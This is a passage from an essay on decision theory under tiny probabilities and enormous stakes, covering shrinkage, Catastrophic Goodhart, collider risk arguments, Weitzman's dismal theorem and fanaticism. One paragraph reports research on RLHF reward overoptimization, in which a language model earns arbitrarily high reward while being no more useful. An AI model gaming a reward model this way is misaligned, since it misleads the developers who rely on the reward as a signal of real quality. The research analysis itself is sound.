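With a = 2, the prior mean is 2, so a rough claim makes almost no difference however large it is. With a = 1 or a = ½, the mugger gains by exaggerating. But there is a worse problem under either of these priors, because an action has an infinite expected value before anyone makes a claim about it. Shrinkage therefore gives some protection against rough claims under a heavy-tailed prior too, provided the prior has a finite mean and the errors are thin-tailed and as large as the claims.

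Shrinking estimates toward a prior gives much weaker protection if the errors don't grow with the claims. Suppose the prior is log-normal, and one standard deviation is a factor of ten for both the true values and the errors. Shrinkage then halves the logarithm of each claim, measured relative to the typical value. A claim of a million times the typical value shrinks to a median of a thousand times that value, and a larger claim would still be worth more. Karnofsky's conclusion requires the error, measured in factors of ten, to grow quickly enough as the claim grows. This is plausible for a stranger's wild assertion, but less so for a calculation based on population figures and physical limits.

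Even for ordinary charities, the result can depend heavily on how widely the prior spreads. David Barry, commenting on the GiveWell post, took an estimate that one type of health programme saves a life for $100 and supposed that this put the programme in the top 5% of charities. A typical charity would then spend about $4,500 to save a life if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but only about $260 if they differ by a factor of ten.

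### Errors with heavier tails than true values

Even if the estimates are not shrunk, choosing higher ones may lead to better options on average, depending on the tails of the errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the true values, selecting for ever higher estimates eventually brings no benefit.

Let V be an option's true value and X the error in its score, so that the score is V + X. A person accepts any option whose score is at least t, without distinguishing between the options that pass. The theorem has four conditions:

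- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which means that P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/P(X > x) tends to 2 as x grows, where X₁ and X₂ are independent errors with the same distribution as X. An enormous total then almost always comes from a single enormous error.
- For some number p greater than 1, tᵖ × P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to 0 as t grows.

Under these conditions, the average true value of the accepted options, E[V | V + X ≥ t], approaches the average over all options, E[V], as t increases. Choosing an option with an extremely high score is then no better on average than choosing at random.

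The table shows how this happens when true values follow a standard normal distribution. It uses the same two kinds of error as the table on the optimizer's curse.

| Lowest accepted score | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 0.02 |

With normal errors, a score of 10 most likely comes from a true value of 5 and an error of 5, because a true value or an error of 10 is much rarer. Stricter selection therefore still picks better options, although their scores are about twice their true values. With heavy-tailed errors, a high score is by far most likely to come from a single large error. Stricter selection helps at first, but beyond a certain point it mostly picks options with larger errors. Someone who knew the distributions of true values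 and errors would therefore prefer options with moderate scores to those with extreme ones.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the opposite can happen. Suppose V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean but no upper limit. If P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to 0, as it does for normal errors, the average true value of the accepted options grows without limit as t rises.

Because p must be greater than 1, slightly heavier tails in the errors are not enough to make selection useless. Suppose the chance of an error above t falls as 1/t² and the chance of a true value above t falls as 1/t²·⁵. As t grows, the chance that a score above t reflects a large true value shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. But in those cases the true value is at least about t, so the average true value among scores above t grows in proportion to √t. With these errors, selection would become useless only if the chance of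 a true value above t fell faster than 1/t³.

If the true values have tails that are heavier by the same margin, extreme scores mostly reflect real differences. The theorem therefore does not imply that estimates of enormous stakes are worthless unless there is reason to think that errors in the estimates have much heavier tails than the stakes themselves. People who make such estimates rarely have enough data to compare the two tails.

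### Errors that depend on the true value

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing a measure too hard is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. If errors are independent of true values, selecting options that score above a high threshold can be useless but is never worse than choosing at random, because a higher true value always makes it easier to pass the threshold. If errors depend on true values, selection can do harm even when the scores are unbiased.

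Suppose that very good and very bad options are equally rare, and that each extra unit of benefit or harm makes an option about 2.72 times rarer. A beneficial option always scores its true value. An option that does h units of harm is equally likely to score h² or −h² − 2h, which average to −h, so the scores are unbiased. For example, an option that does 10 units of harm scores either 100 or −120. An option that scores 100 is then almost certainly harmful, because options that do 10 units of harm are vastly more common than options worth 100.

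Thin-tailed errors don't solve this problem by themselves. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which true values follow a standard normal distribution and only the mediocre options, worth between −1 and 1, have errors. These errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre options, so the average true value approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the mediocre options, the highest scores still favour those worth nearly 1.)

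Kwa and colleagues mainly applied their analysis to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, which predicts human ratings. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the language model's original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the rewards are heavy-tailed, some ways of behaving earn arbitrarily high rewards with almost no penalty while being no more useful than the original. In 2024 they tested two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized, and found that the rewards mostly looked thin-tailed, although one model's results on random text were ambiguous. Yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) had reported that pushing rewards too high made performance worse. Kwa and colleagues think this most likely happened because the errors were not independent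 of true quality.

Estimates of enormous stakes probably tend to have larger errors, because projects that could change the far future are harder to evaluate than bednets. Many of these projects could also do great harm as well as great good. A doner who searches thousands of them for the highest estimate may therefore choose one whose estimate has a large error and whose true value could even be negative.

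## How doubt about the model can enlarge the risk

Doubts about a tiny estimated probability of disaster usually make the disaster look more likely, whereas doubts about the estimates made the mugger's promise and the speculative charities look less valuable. A calculated risk of one in a billion is the true risk only if the calculation is right, and the chance that a long scientific argument contains a serious mistake is far higher than one in a billion.

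Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a standard rule of probability. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Here P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the only one of these figures that a safety study normally provides. Suppose a study puts it at 10⁻⁹. A reader finds the argument very solid and gives it a 10⁻³ chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks a catastrophe unlikely even if there is a flaw, and gives that a probability of 10⁻³ too. Then

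P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the study's figure. A more impressive calculation would make almost no difference. If the study had put the risk at 10⁻²⁰, or had claimed to prove the catastrophe impossible, the answer would still be one in a million.

A flaw in a study's argument could also mean that the true risk is lower than the study's figure. The formula averages P(X|A) and P(X|not A), weighted by the chance that the argument is sound, so doubt moves the result towards P(X|not A), whether that is higher or lower. The same doubts would reduce a calculated risk of 10% to 9.99%. But doubt will usually raise an estimate of one in a billion, because almost any other figure is higher.

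### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues estimate the chance of a flaw partly from retractions. In a large database of biomedical papers, journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000. Under a statistical model, the estimated rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious errors is probably higher still.

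An argument can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in its calculations. The chance that it is sound is therefore

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct).

Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because his theory left out radioactive heating, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 after one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

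Calculation errors are the easiest to count. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though a mistake could kill someone. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of statistical results. Ord and colleagues think risk analysts are more careful than this, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest that about one in 1,000 simple calculations contains a mistake. Most of these errors are too small to overturn a conclusion. A rounding error, for example, would not change a finding that an experiment is safe, so these error rates are higher than the chance of a flaw that matters.

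### Particle colliders

The main test case is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York State, some people worried that it might create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the Earth into the same kind of matter. A 1999 analysis by Dar and colleagues put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Its evidence was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars.

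The safety analysis for the RHIC particle collider took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere, which is more than a million times the calculated annual risk. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the safety case. Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if such collisions destroyed most planets, all observers would live on the ones that had escaped. After correcting for this, they put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² per year.

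The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was that it might create black holes. Giddings and Mangano gave three reasons for thinking it safe. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. Any that did not evaporate should keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced black holes that stopped inside the Earth without doing harm. Even if black holes were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

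Each argument protects against failures in the others. If each had a one-in-100 chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. But a one-in-1,000 chance of a mistake common to all three would raise that chance to about one in 1,000. Mangano later spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). If the argument behind that figure had even a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the figure would matter to the overall risk only if the risk given a flaw were below about 10⁻³⁶.

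Ord and colleagues worked backwards from a level of risk that society might accept. With a world population of about 6.5 billion at the time, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths would require the probability of destroying the Earth to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of destroying the Earth given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overconfident to assume the probability was that low without further argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

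### The risk if the argument fails

The thousandfold increase in the first example depends on P(X|not A) being as high as 10⁻³. If it were 10⁻⁶, the total risk would be only 2 × 10⁻⁹. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to give P(X|not A).

A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so discovering a flaw mostly takes people back to what they would have believed without the argument. For RHIC, the limit on the risk was even lower in the corrected analysis than in the original. One way to estimate P(X|not A) is to list what else would have to be true for a disaster to happen. Strange matter would have to be more stable than ordinary matter, the collider would have to produce negatively charged pieces of it, and these would have to react readily with ordinary nuclei. If each condition independently had a 1% chance of holding, the risk would be one in a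 million even without the cosmic-ray argument. Such figures rest on expert judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses risks from AI, argues that risk managers often have nothing better and can't avoid using it when doing nothing is also a choice.

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They use a version of the many-muggers reply, that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as dangerous. They also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that readers should take the study's 10⁻⁹ at face value and a 10% chance that the right figure is 10⁻⁶, the risk is about 10⁻⁷.

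Doubt of this kind also weakens the leverage penalty, which protected the victim of Pascal's mugger by making a claim less probable the more lives it involved. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the reasoning behind the penalty is wrong, and that if it is wrong, the mugger has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest whatever number he names. The probability that he is honest is then at least 10⁻²⁵, so a large enough number makes his offer worth accepting. The victim can prevent this only if the probability shrinks as the stake grows under every theory they take seriously.

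### Uncertainty across orders of magnitude

Doubt can also enlarge the stakes. Suppose an analyst estimates that a disaster would cost 1 unit but thinks the true cost is equally likely to be a tenth of that or ten times as much. The expected cost is

½ × 0.1 + ½ × 10 = 5.05,

about five times the estimate. Being wrong by a factor of ten in either direction looks balanced, but the high figure adds 9 units while the low one removes only 0.9. With a factor of 100, the expected cost is about 50 times the estimate.

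Uncertainty was a reason to shrink large estimates in the last section, but here it raises the expected cost because the analyst in the example has already considered all the evidence and still finds both costs equally likely. In the shrinkage formula, the uncertainty is about the error in one estimate, before the analyst combines that estimate with a prior. If the prior makes the high cost a hundred times less likely than the low one, the expected cost is only about 0.2. The expected cost exceeds the estimate only if the high cost has more than a one-in-11 chance of being right.

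The table shows both effects together. The prior is log-normal with a median of 1, and one standard deviation of error in the estimate is a factor of ten.

| Estimate | Expected value if true values vary by a factor of 10 | Expected value if true values vary by a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 12 | 53 |
| 1,000 | 119 | 2,090 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,760 | 526,000 |

An estimate of 1,000 shrinks to 119 under the narrower prior but more than doubles under the wider one. In this model, the correction raises any estimate below the prior mean and lowers any estimate above it. The prior mean is about 14 in the middle column and about 40,000 in the last, because rare large values raise it far above the typical value. The collider formula works the same way, with P(X|not A) in place of the prior mean. So doubt tends to raise a very low estimate of risk and lower a very high estimate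 of the stakes. For estimates in between, whether doubt raises or lowers them depends on how common extreme values are, which is usually the hardest thing to know.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Doubt about how widely outcomes vary can make an expected loss infinite. Weitzman (2009) called this result the dismal theorem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. The theorem concerns how much people today should give up for one extra unit of consumption that is certain to arrive in about two centuries, an amount that can be thought of as the price of insurance against a poor future.

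Consumption is 1 today and C in the future, after subtracting climate damage. An extra unit is worth more to people who have less. With a common utility function and a typical risk-aversion coefficient of 2, its value to people in the future is 1/C². If y is the natural logarithm of C, this value equals e⁻²ʸ, which rises exponentially as y falls. Without a discount for time, the price of insurance is the expected value of e⁻²ʸ.

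If y has a normal distribution with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, the price is finite:

E[e⁻²ʸ] = exp(2s² − 2μ).

But if people don't know s and have to estimate it from n past observations, they must average over many normal distributions, some much wider than others. With the priors that Weitzman uses, the result is a Student-t distribution, which looks like a normal distribution in the middle but has heavier tails. Its probability density falls only as a power of the distance from the mean, while e⁻²ʸ grows exponentially.

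The table compares the two distributions when μ is 0. The normal distribution has a known standard deviation of 1, and the Student-t distribution comes from ten observations with that same spread and a standard prior. Using only ten observations leaves far more uncertainty than is realistic, but it makes the effect easy to see.

| Value of y | Consumption, compared with today | Value of an extra unit | Value × normal density | Value × Student-t density |
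|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 14% | 55 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 22,000 | 0.03 | 8.7 |
| −10 | 0.005% | 490 million | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 350 |
| −20 | 0.0000002% | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 10⁻⁷⁰ | 120 million |

The price of insurance is the area under the curve of these products. It is 7.4 with the normal distribution but infinite with the Student-t distribution, because there the products keep growing as consumption falls.

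More data postpones the problem but doesn't remove it. With 1,000 observations, the products shrink until consumption is below 10⁻²¹⁶ of today's level, then grow without limit as consumption falls further. Weitzman shows that the result also holds when the underlying distribution isn't normal, as long as people are uncertain about its scale and their risk aversion never falls towards zero.

#### The cap and the value of a statistical life

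Nobody could survive on 10⁻²¹⁶ of today's consumption, so the infinite price depends on outcomes that have no practical meaning. Weitzman therefore sets a minimum level of consumption, D, at which civilization or life itself ends. He chooses D using the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to reduce small risks of death. If someone would give up 0.1% of their consumption to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of dying, they value their life at 100 times their consumption. This multiple is denoted λ.

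With risk aversion of 2 and a utility of zero at D, the utility of consumption C is 1/D − 1/C. Today's life, with C equal to 1, then has a utility of 1/D − 1, and a little extra consumption adds utility at a rate of 1. The ratio of the two is λ, so

λ = 1/D − 1, or D = 1/(1 + λ).

Studies of individual lives suggest that λ is around 100. Weitzman thinks it should be much higher for civilization as a whole, but gives no firm figure. The next table uses the distributions from the previous one to show how much depends on λ. The last column shows the share of consumption people should be willing to give up to remove a 0.5% risk of falling to the minimum.

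| λ | Minimum consumption | Price of insurance, known spread | Price of insurance, ten observations | Payment to remove a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 7.4 | 22 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 7.4 | 70 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 7.4 | 380 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 7.4 | 61,000 | 99.98% |

The cap has almost no effect on the price when people know the spread, because they are so unlikely to reach it, but it largely determines the price when they have to estimate the spread. For any fixed λ, enough data would bring the price close to its true value. But however much data people have, a large enough λ makes the price as high as one likes. The result therefore depends on whether one increases λ or the amount of data first, just as the order matters when a prize grows and its probability shrinks.

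Weitzman applied this to climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. From 22 studies available in 2007, he inferred a 5% chance that sensitivity exceeds 7°C. After adding feedbacks such as methane from thawing permafrost, he assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". He considered other disasters less worrying because people know more about them. Astronomers, for example, know how often large asteroids hit the Earth. He put the chance of such an impact over two centuries at about a ten-thousandth of the chance of extreme warming.

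### Objections to the dismal theorem

William Nordhaus, an economist who pioneered cost-benefit models of climate change, accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters. But in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he argued that the theorem's conditions are too restrictive to cover most uncertain risks. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he added that without a cap, the utility function implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of an impact is one in 10 to the power of a million. This is a good reason to reject the uncapped version. With a cap and λ at 1,000, however, removing a one-in-10-billion risk of falling to the minimum is worth only a ten-millionth of consumption.

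Nordhaus also looked at how often economies collapse. Across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, about 11% of ten-year periods included a fall in output per person of at least 15%. If the chance of consumption falling below a fraction c of its previous level is proportional to cᵃ, the price of insurance is infinite only if risk aversion is at least a. Estimates of a ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5. Taking 3 as representative, he concluded that risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. The threshold should probably be 3, since he seems to have used an estimate for cumulative probability in a formula for probability density. The lowest estimates of a are not far above the risk aversion of 2 that Weitzman assumed. National collapses are also an imperfect guide to a global one, because a ruined country can still trade with its neighbours and receive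 aid from them.

The two also disagreed about the climate data. Nordhaus objected to averaging the upper limits of separate studies, because combining independent studies should narrow the uncertainty. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replied that the studies used different models, and that even a 2% chance of such high climate sensitivity would be disturbing. Nordhaus later used ice-core records to argue for an upper limit of about 12°C, which would rule out an infinite expected loss. But limiting the temperature would not by itself limit the harm, and Weitzman had already argued that nobody knows how much damage extreme warming would do, since economic models extend formulas designed for mild warming.

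Another objection is that the theorem doesn't evaluate any policy. Nordhaus gives the example of an asteroid so large that nothing could stop it. The expected loss might be enormous, but it would not affect what anyone should do. Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, show that even where the theorem's method applies, society should devote only a finite amount to protection. Only the first tiny unit of insurance has an infinite price. Once people have secured 1% of today's consumption for the future, an extra unit can never be worth more than 10,000 units of today's consumption, however bad the climate becomes. This assumes that the savings survive. If extreme warming could destroy them too, the value of protection might again have no limit.

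*On welfare frameworks and catastrophic climate risks* (Millner, 2013) groups criticisms of the theorem by whether they challenge its relevance to policy, its heavy tails or its utility function. Millner accepts that the first two kinds are formally valid. These criticisms show that the theorem does not by itself justify unlimited spending on the climate.

Weitzman agreed that nobody would pay an infinite amount. He argued that removing the infinity leaves a large finite number whose size depends on how the analyst removed it. He also doubted that people could wait and correct course later, because about 35% of the carbon dioxide they emit will still be in the air after a century and about 20% after a thousand years. Weitzman (2011) stressed that he cared more about these basic ideas than about the mathematics of the theorem. CleanTechnica's *How climate economics got the risks wrong* (2026),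 a trade publication's commentary rather than new research, makes a similar criticism, arguing that DICE, Nordhaus's climate model, averages away catastrophic outcomes.

Nordhaus suggests a practical test that works whether or not any expectation is infinite. Suppose planners must decide how far buildings must be from a fault line. They first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year, then repeat the analysis with cutoffs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the recommended distance stays near 100 metres, they can safely ignore the rarest earthquakes. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, there is no best distance, and the choice of cutoff effectively determines the policy.

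## Arguments for and against letting enormous stakes decide

Errors in the estimates are a good reason to distrust many long shots, but they don't settle what to do when the odds and the prize are both known. Beckstead and Thomas imagine such a choice for a dying person, to whom God has given a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999. His next offer is 100 years with probability 0.999², and each later offer again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. The person dies that night, after 50,000 exchanges have left them with a ticket for 10 to the power of 50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

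Each exchange of a slightly lower probability for a much larger prize seems worthwhile, but a long series of them seems disastrous. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory about the value of gambles must accept fanaticism, accept timidity or reject transitivity. Timidity is the view that, however strictly one defines "slight", some slight cut in probability cannot be offset by any increase in the prize.

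If timidity is false, a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for a slight cut in probability. A finite number of slight cuts can take the probability from certainty down to any level above zero. If each gamble in the series is better than the one before, transitivity makes the last better than the first. This gives us fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough prize is better than a smaller prize for certain.

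The philanthropist's safe bet can start a similar chain. Each step in the table multiplies the probability by 0.99 and the number of lives by ten.

| Step | Chance of success | Lives saved if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 99% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 90% | 10¹³ |
| 100 | 37% | 10¹⁰³ |
| 500 | 0.7% | 10⁵⁰³ |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10¹⁰⁰³ |

After 2,062 steps the chance is below one in a billion. To keep the safe bet, the philanthropist must refuse some step. The agent whose utility from saving n lives was n/(n + 1,000,000) accepts five steps and refuses the sixth, because it prefers a 95% chance of saving 100 million people to a 94% chance of saving a billion.

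Accepting only smaller and smaller cuts in probability does not avoid both fanaticism and timidity. A commenter on the forum post *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager* gives the series 1, 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, which never falls below a half. But once the probability is very close to a half, one slight cut would take it to a half and another would take it lower. Someone who refuses both cuts is timid by Beckstead and Thomas's definition.

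They also argue that refusing even a single step is harder to defend than it looks. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of triggering a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. A modified mechanism would save 10,000, but 1% of the time it would malfunction and save only 999. A further modification would save 100,000, or 998 in a malfunction. After 1,000 modifications, the mechanism saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people when it works and nobody when it malfunctions, so the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%. Each modification has a 0.1% chance of saving one fewer life and a 9.9% chance of saving at least 9,000 more. Anyone who would refuse the fall from 10% to 9.9%, however many more lives could be saved, must reject at least one of these modifications.

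*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) adds that people who reject fanaticism may have to treat the same gamble differently at different scales. The agent that refused the sixth step prefers a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people to saving one for certain. But if both numbers are a million times larger, it prefers saving a million for certain to a 1% chance of saving a billion. Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either accept such reversals or let tiny differences in probability have absurdly large effects.

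Wilkinson concedes that some people will find refusing a step in the chain less strange than accepting the last gamble, so the chain doesn't prove fanaticism. But it weakens the objection that fanaticism is counterintuitive, since the alternatives are counterintuitive too.

### Dyson's Wager

It is sometimes right to make a sacrifice that will almost certainly turn out to be pointless. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, describes a woman with a slight cough who stays away from her mother's birthday party to protect her grandfather. The cough is probably an allergy, but there is a small chance it is COVID-19. Fanatics extend this reasoning to any probability above zero, provided the stakes are large enough.

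Wilkinson's choice between bednets and positronium research is a far more extreme case. Wilkinson calls it Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who suggested positronium as a medium for computation. The research could produce infinitely many blissful lives, whereas fanaticism concerns only finite stakes. But if fanaticism is true, the research would be better than the bednets even if it could produce only some large enough finite number of blissful lives, however unlikely it was to succeed. Infinitely many blissful lives are better still, so the actual research dominates that finite gamble, and a fanatic must fund it.

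Beckstead and Thomas call this result infinity obsession and count it as a drawback of fanaticism. Only proof that success is impossible will change a fanatic's mind about pursuing an infinite prize, whereas better evidence about the odds can do so if the prize is finite.

The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once, so nobody has time to repeat an extreme long shot until it succeeds. Monton therefore sees no reason to accept one. Wilkinson grants that this is persuasive when someone is choosing only for themselves. But how well the world goes depends on the choices of a vast number of people, and if they all accept long shots, some will succeed. This is a reasonable answer when the odds are one in a billion and billions of people face independent gambles. At odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰, human history will never contain enough gambles to make a success likely. Wilkinson suggests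 that the universe may contain infinitely many decision-makers, but a donor on Earth probably shouldn't rely on their luck.

### Distant galaxies and ancient Egypt

A stronger argument for fanaticism starts from the idea that people can ignore whatever their choices don't affect. Beckstead and Thomas argue that timid people can't do this. Suppose a timid person prefers a 10% chance of 1,000 good lives to a 9.9% chance of any larger number. They must choose between a small and a large plan for creating good lives in our galaxy. Another galaxy, which they cannot affect, has a 9.9% chance of containing 1,000 good lives.

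| | Probability 9.9% | Probability 0.1% | Probability 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the other galaxy | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Lives the small plan adds | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Lives the large plan adds | 10¹⁵ | 0 | 0 |
| Total with the small plan | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Total with the large plan | 10¹⁵ + 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The large plan is 99 times as likely as the small plan to create any lives, and it would create a trillion times as many. Yet in total lives, the small plan gives a 10% chance of 1,000 and the large plan gives a 9.9% chance of a vast number, so the timid person must choose the small plan. Because timidity has to hold for every standard of what counts as slight, Beckstead and Thomas can make the case more extreme, with a large plan that is a trillion times as likely to succeed.

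The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed an objection to the view that people should maximize average welfare. On that view, whether a couple should have a child could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Wilkinson's Egyptology argument is named after this objection. Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism have a similar problem, because their choices between gambles could depend on what happened in the distant past.

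For example, suppose the agent with the bounded utility function can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-10,000 chance of saving 10¹⁵. If no other lives count, it saves the 1,000. But suppose its utility depends on all the good lives there have ever been and, for simplicity, that the only others were in ancient Egypt. The agent then saves the 1,000 if there were fewer than about 9 million of those lives, and takes the long shot if there were more. More past lives bring the agent closer to its utility ceiling, which reduces the value of saving 1,000 people by a larger proportion than the value of saving 10¹⁵. A discovery about the population of ancient Egypt could therefore reverse its decision.

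Fanatics can have this problem too. The agent whose utility is the square root of the number of lives is a fanatic, but it chooses the philanthropist's safe bet if nobody else has ever lived and the long shot if there have been more than about 250 million other good lives. An expected-value maximizer avoids the problem because the past adds the same amount to both options. The argument is therefore a reason to maximize expected value, and it counts against risk-averse fanatics as well as people who reject fanaticism.

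Wilkinson's related Indology argument concerns someone who doesn't know how much good the past contained, but who would choose the safe bet whatever they learned about ancient India. A small sure gain lifts the world's total value above a given level only if the total was already just below it, while an enormous prize can do so from far below. If the person is uncertain enough, a long shot with a higher expected value can therefore have a better chance of reaching any given level. Dominance then requires them to choose the long shot, even though they know that studying Indian history would lead them to choose the safe bet.

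### The same chances for every person

In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026), the argument for fanaticism that Tarsney finds most compelling has Anteriority as its central premise. This is the principle that two options are equally good if they give every possible person the same chances of the same lives. The idea is that individuals are what matters, so if no individual has a reason to prefer either option, neither is better.

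The argument also needs transitivity and two other premises. The first is that adding enough people with good lives to any outcome can make it better than any other. The second, called Superdominance, is that one option is better than another if every possible result of the first option is better than every possible result of the second.

Suppose adding 5,000 people with good lives would be better than saving 1,000 existing people. The table shows two gambles with four equally likely states. Each group consists of 5,000 possible people, and a dash means the group never exists.

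| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spread out** | | | | |
| Group A | 5,000 | – | – | – |
| Group B | – | 5,000 | – | – |
| Group C | – | – | 5,000 | – |
| Group D | – | – | – | 5,000 |
| Total added | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| **Concentrated** | | | | |
| Group A | 5,000 | – | – | – |
| Group B | 5,000 | – | – | – |
| Group C | 5,000 | – | – | – |
| Group D | 5,000 | – | – | – |
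| Total added | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The spread-out gamble adds 5,000 people in every state, so by Superdominance it is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. The concentrated gamble gives each possible person the same one-in-four chance of a good life as the spread-out gamble, so by Anteriority the two gambles are equally good. A one-in-four chance of adding 20,000 people is therefore better than saving 1,000 lives for certain.

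The same reasoning, applied to a billion states and a billion groups, implies that a one-in-a-billion chance of adding 5 trillion people is better than saving 1,000. The argument does not rely on the premise that people should maximize expected value, or on any measure of how much better one outcome is than another.

Some philosophers would reject the premise about adding people, perhaps because they think that populations of different sizes can't be compared or that no amount of happiness can make up for certain kinds of suffering. But many theories of population ethics accept it, including some on which each additional life matters less as the population grows. Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* defends a more limited form of fanaticism that applies only to rescues.

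### A gamble better than all of its prizes

The simplest objection to fanaticism is that its consequences are hard to believe, as in Tarsney's choice between 100 years of happiness and a gamble that will almost certainly bring instant death. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* presents such consequences as an apparent counterexample to expected-value theory.

A more formal objection uses a generalized St. Petersburg gamble, which Tarsney constructs, as do Beckstead and Thomas. The construction starts with a prize of 1. Fanaticism implies that some prize is large enough that a ½ chance of it is better than getting 1 for certain. Another prize is large enough that a ¼ chance of it is better than getting the previous prize for certain, and so on without end. A fair coin is tossed until it lands tails, and if that happens on toss n, the gamble pays the nth prize. The table gives prizes that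 work for someone who maximizes expected value.

| First tails on toss | Probability | Prize | Value of this chance alone | Previous prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 32 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 512 | 64 | 32 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16,384 | 1,024 | 512 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1,048,576 | 32,768 | 16,384 |

Even on its own, the chance of winning each prize is better than getting the previous prize for certain. The gamble includes all these chances, so it is better than every prize it can yield. Other fanatics may need different prizes, but fanaticism implies that suitable ones exist.

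Suppose a fanatic holds one of these gambles and could swap it for another that uses a separate coin. Whatever prize the first one yields, the fanatic would rather have the second, yet before the tosses neither is better than the other. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, trace such problems to a violation of what they call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle says that if one option would be better whichever of infinitely many possibilities came true, it is better now. They also point out that no outcome could be exactly as good as such a gamble, which is better than any of its prizes and worse than anything infinitely good.

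### A money pump with two coins

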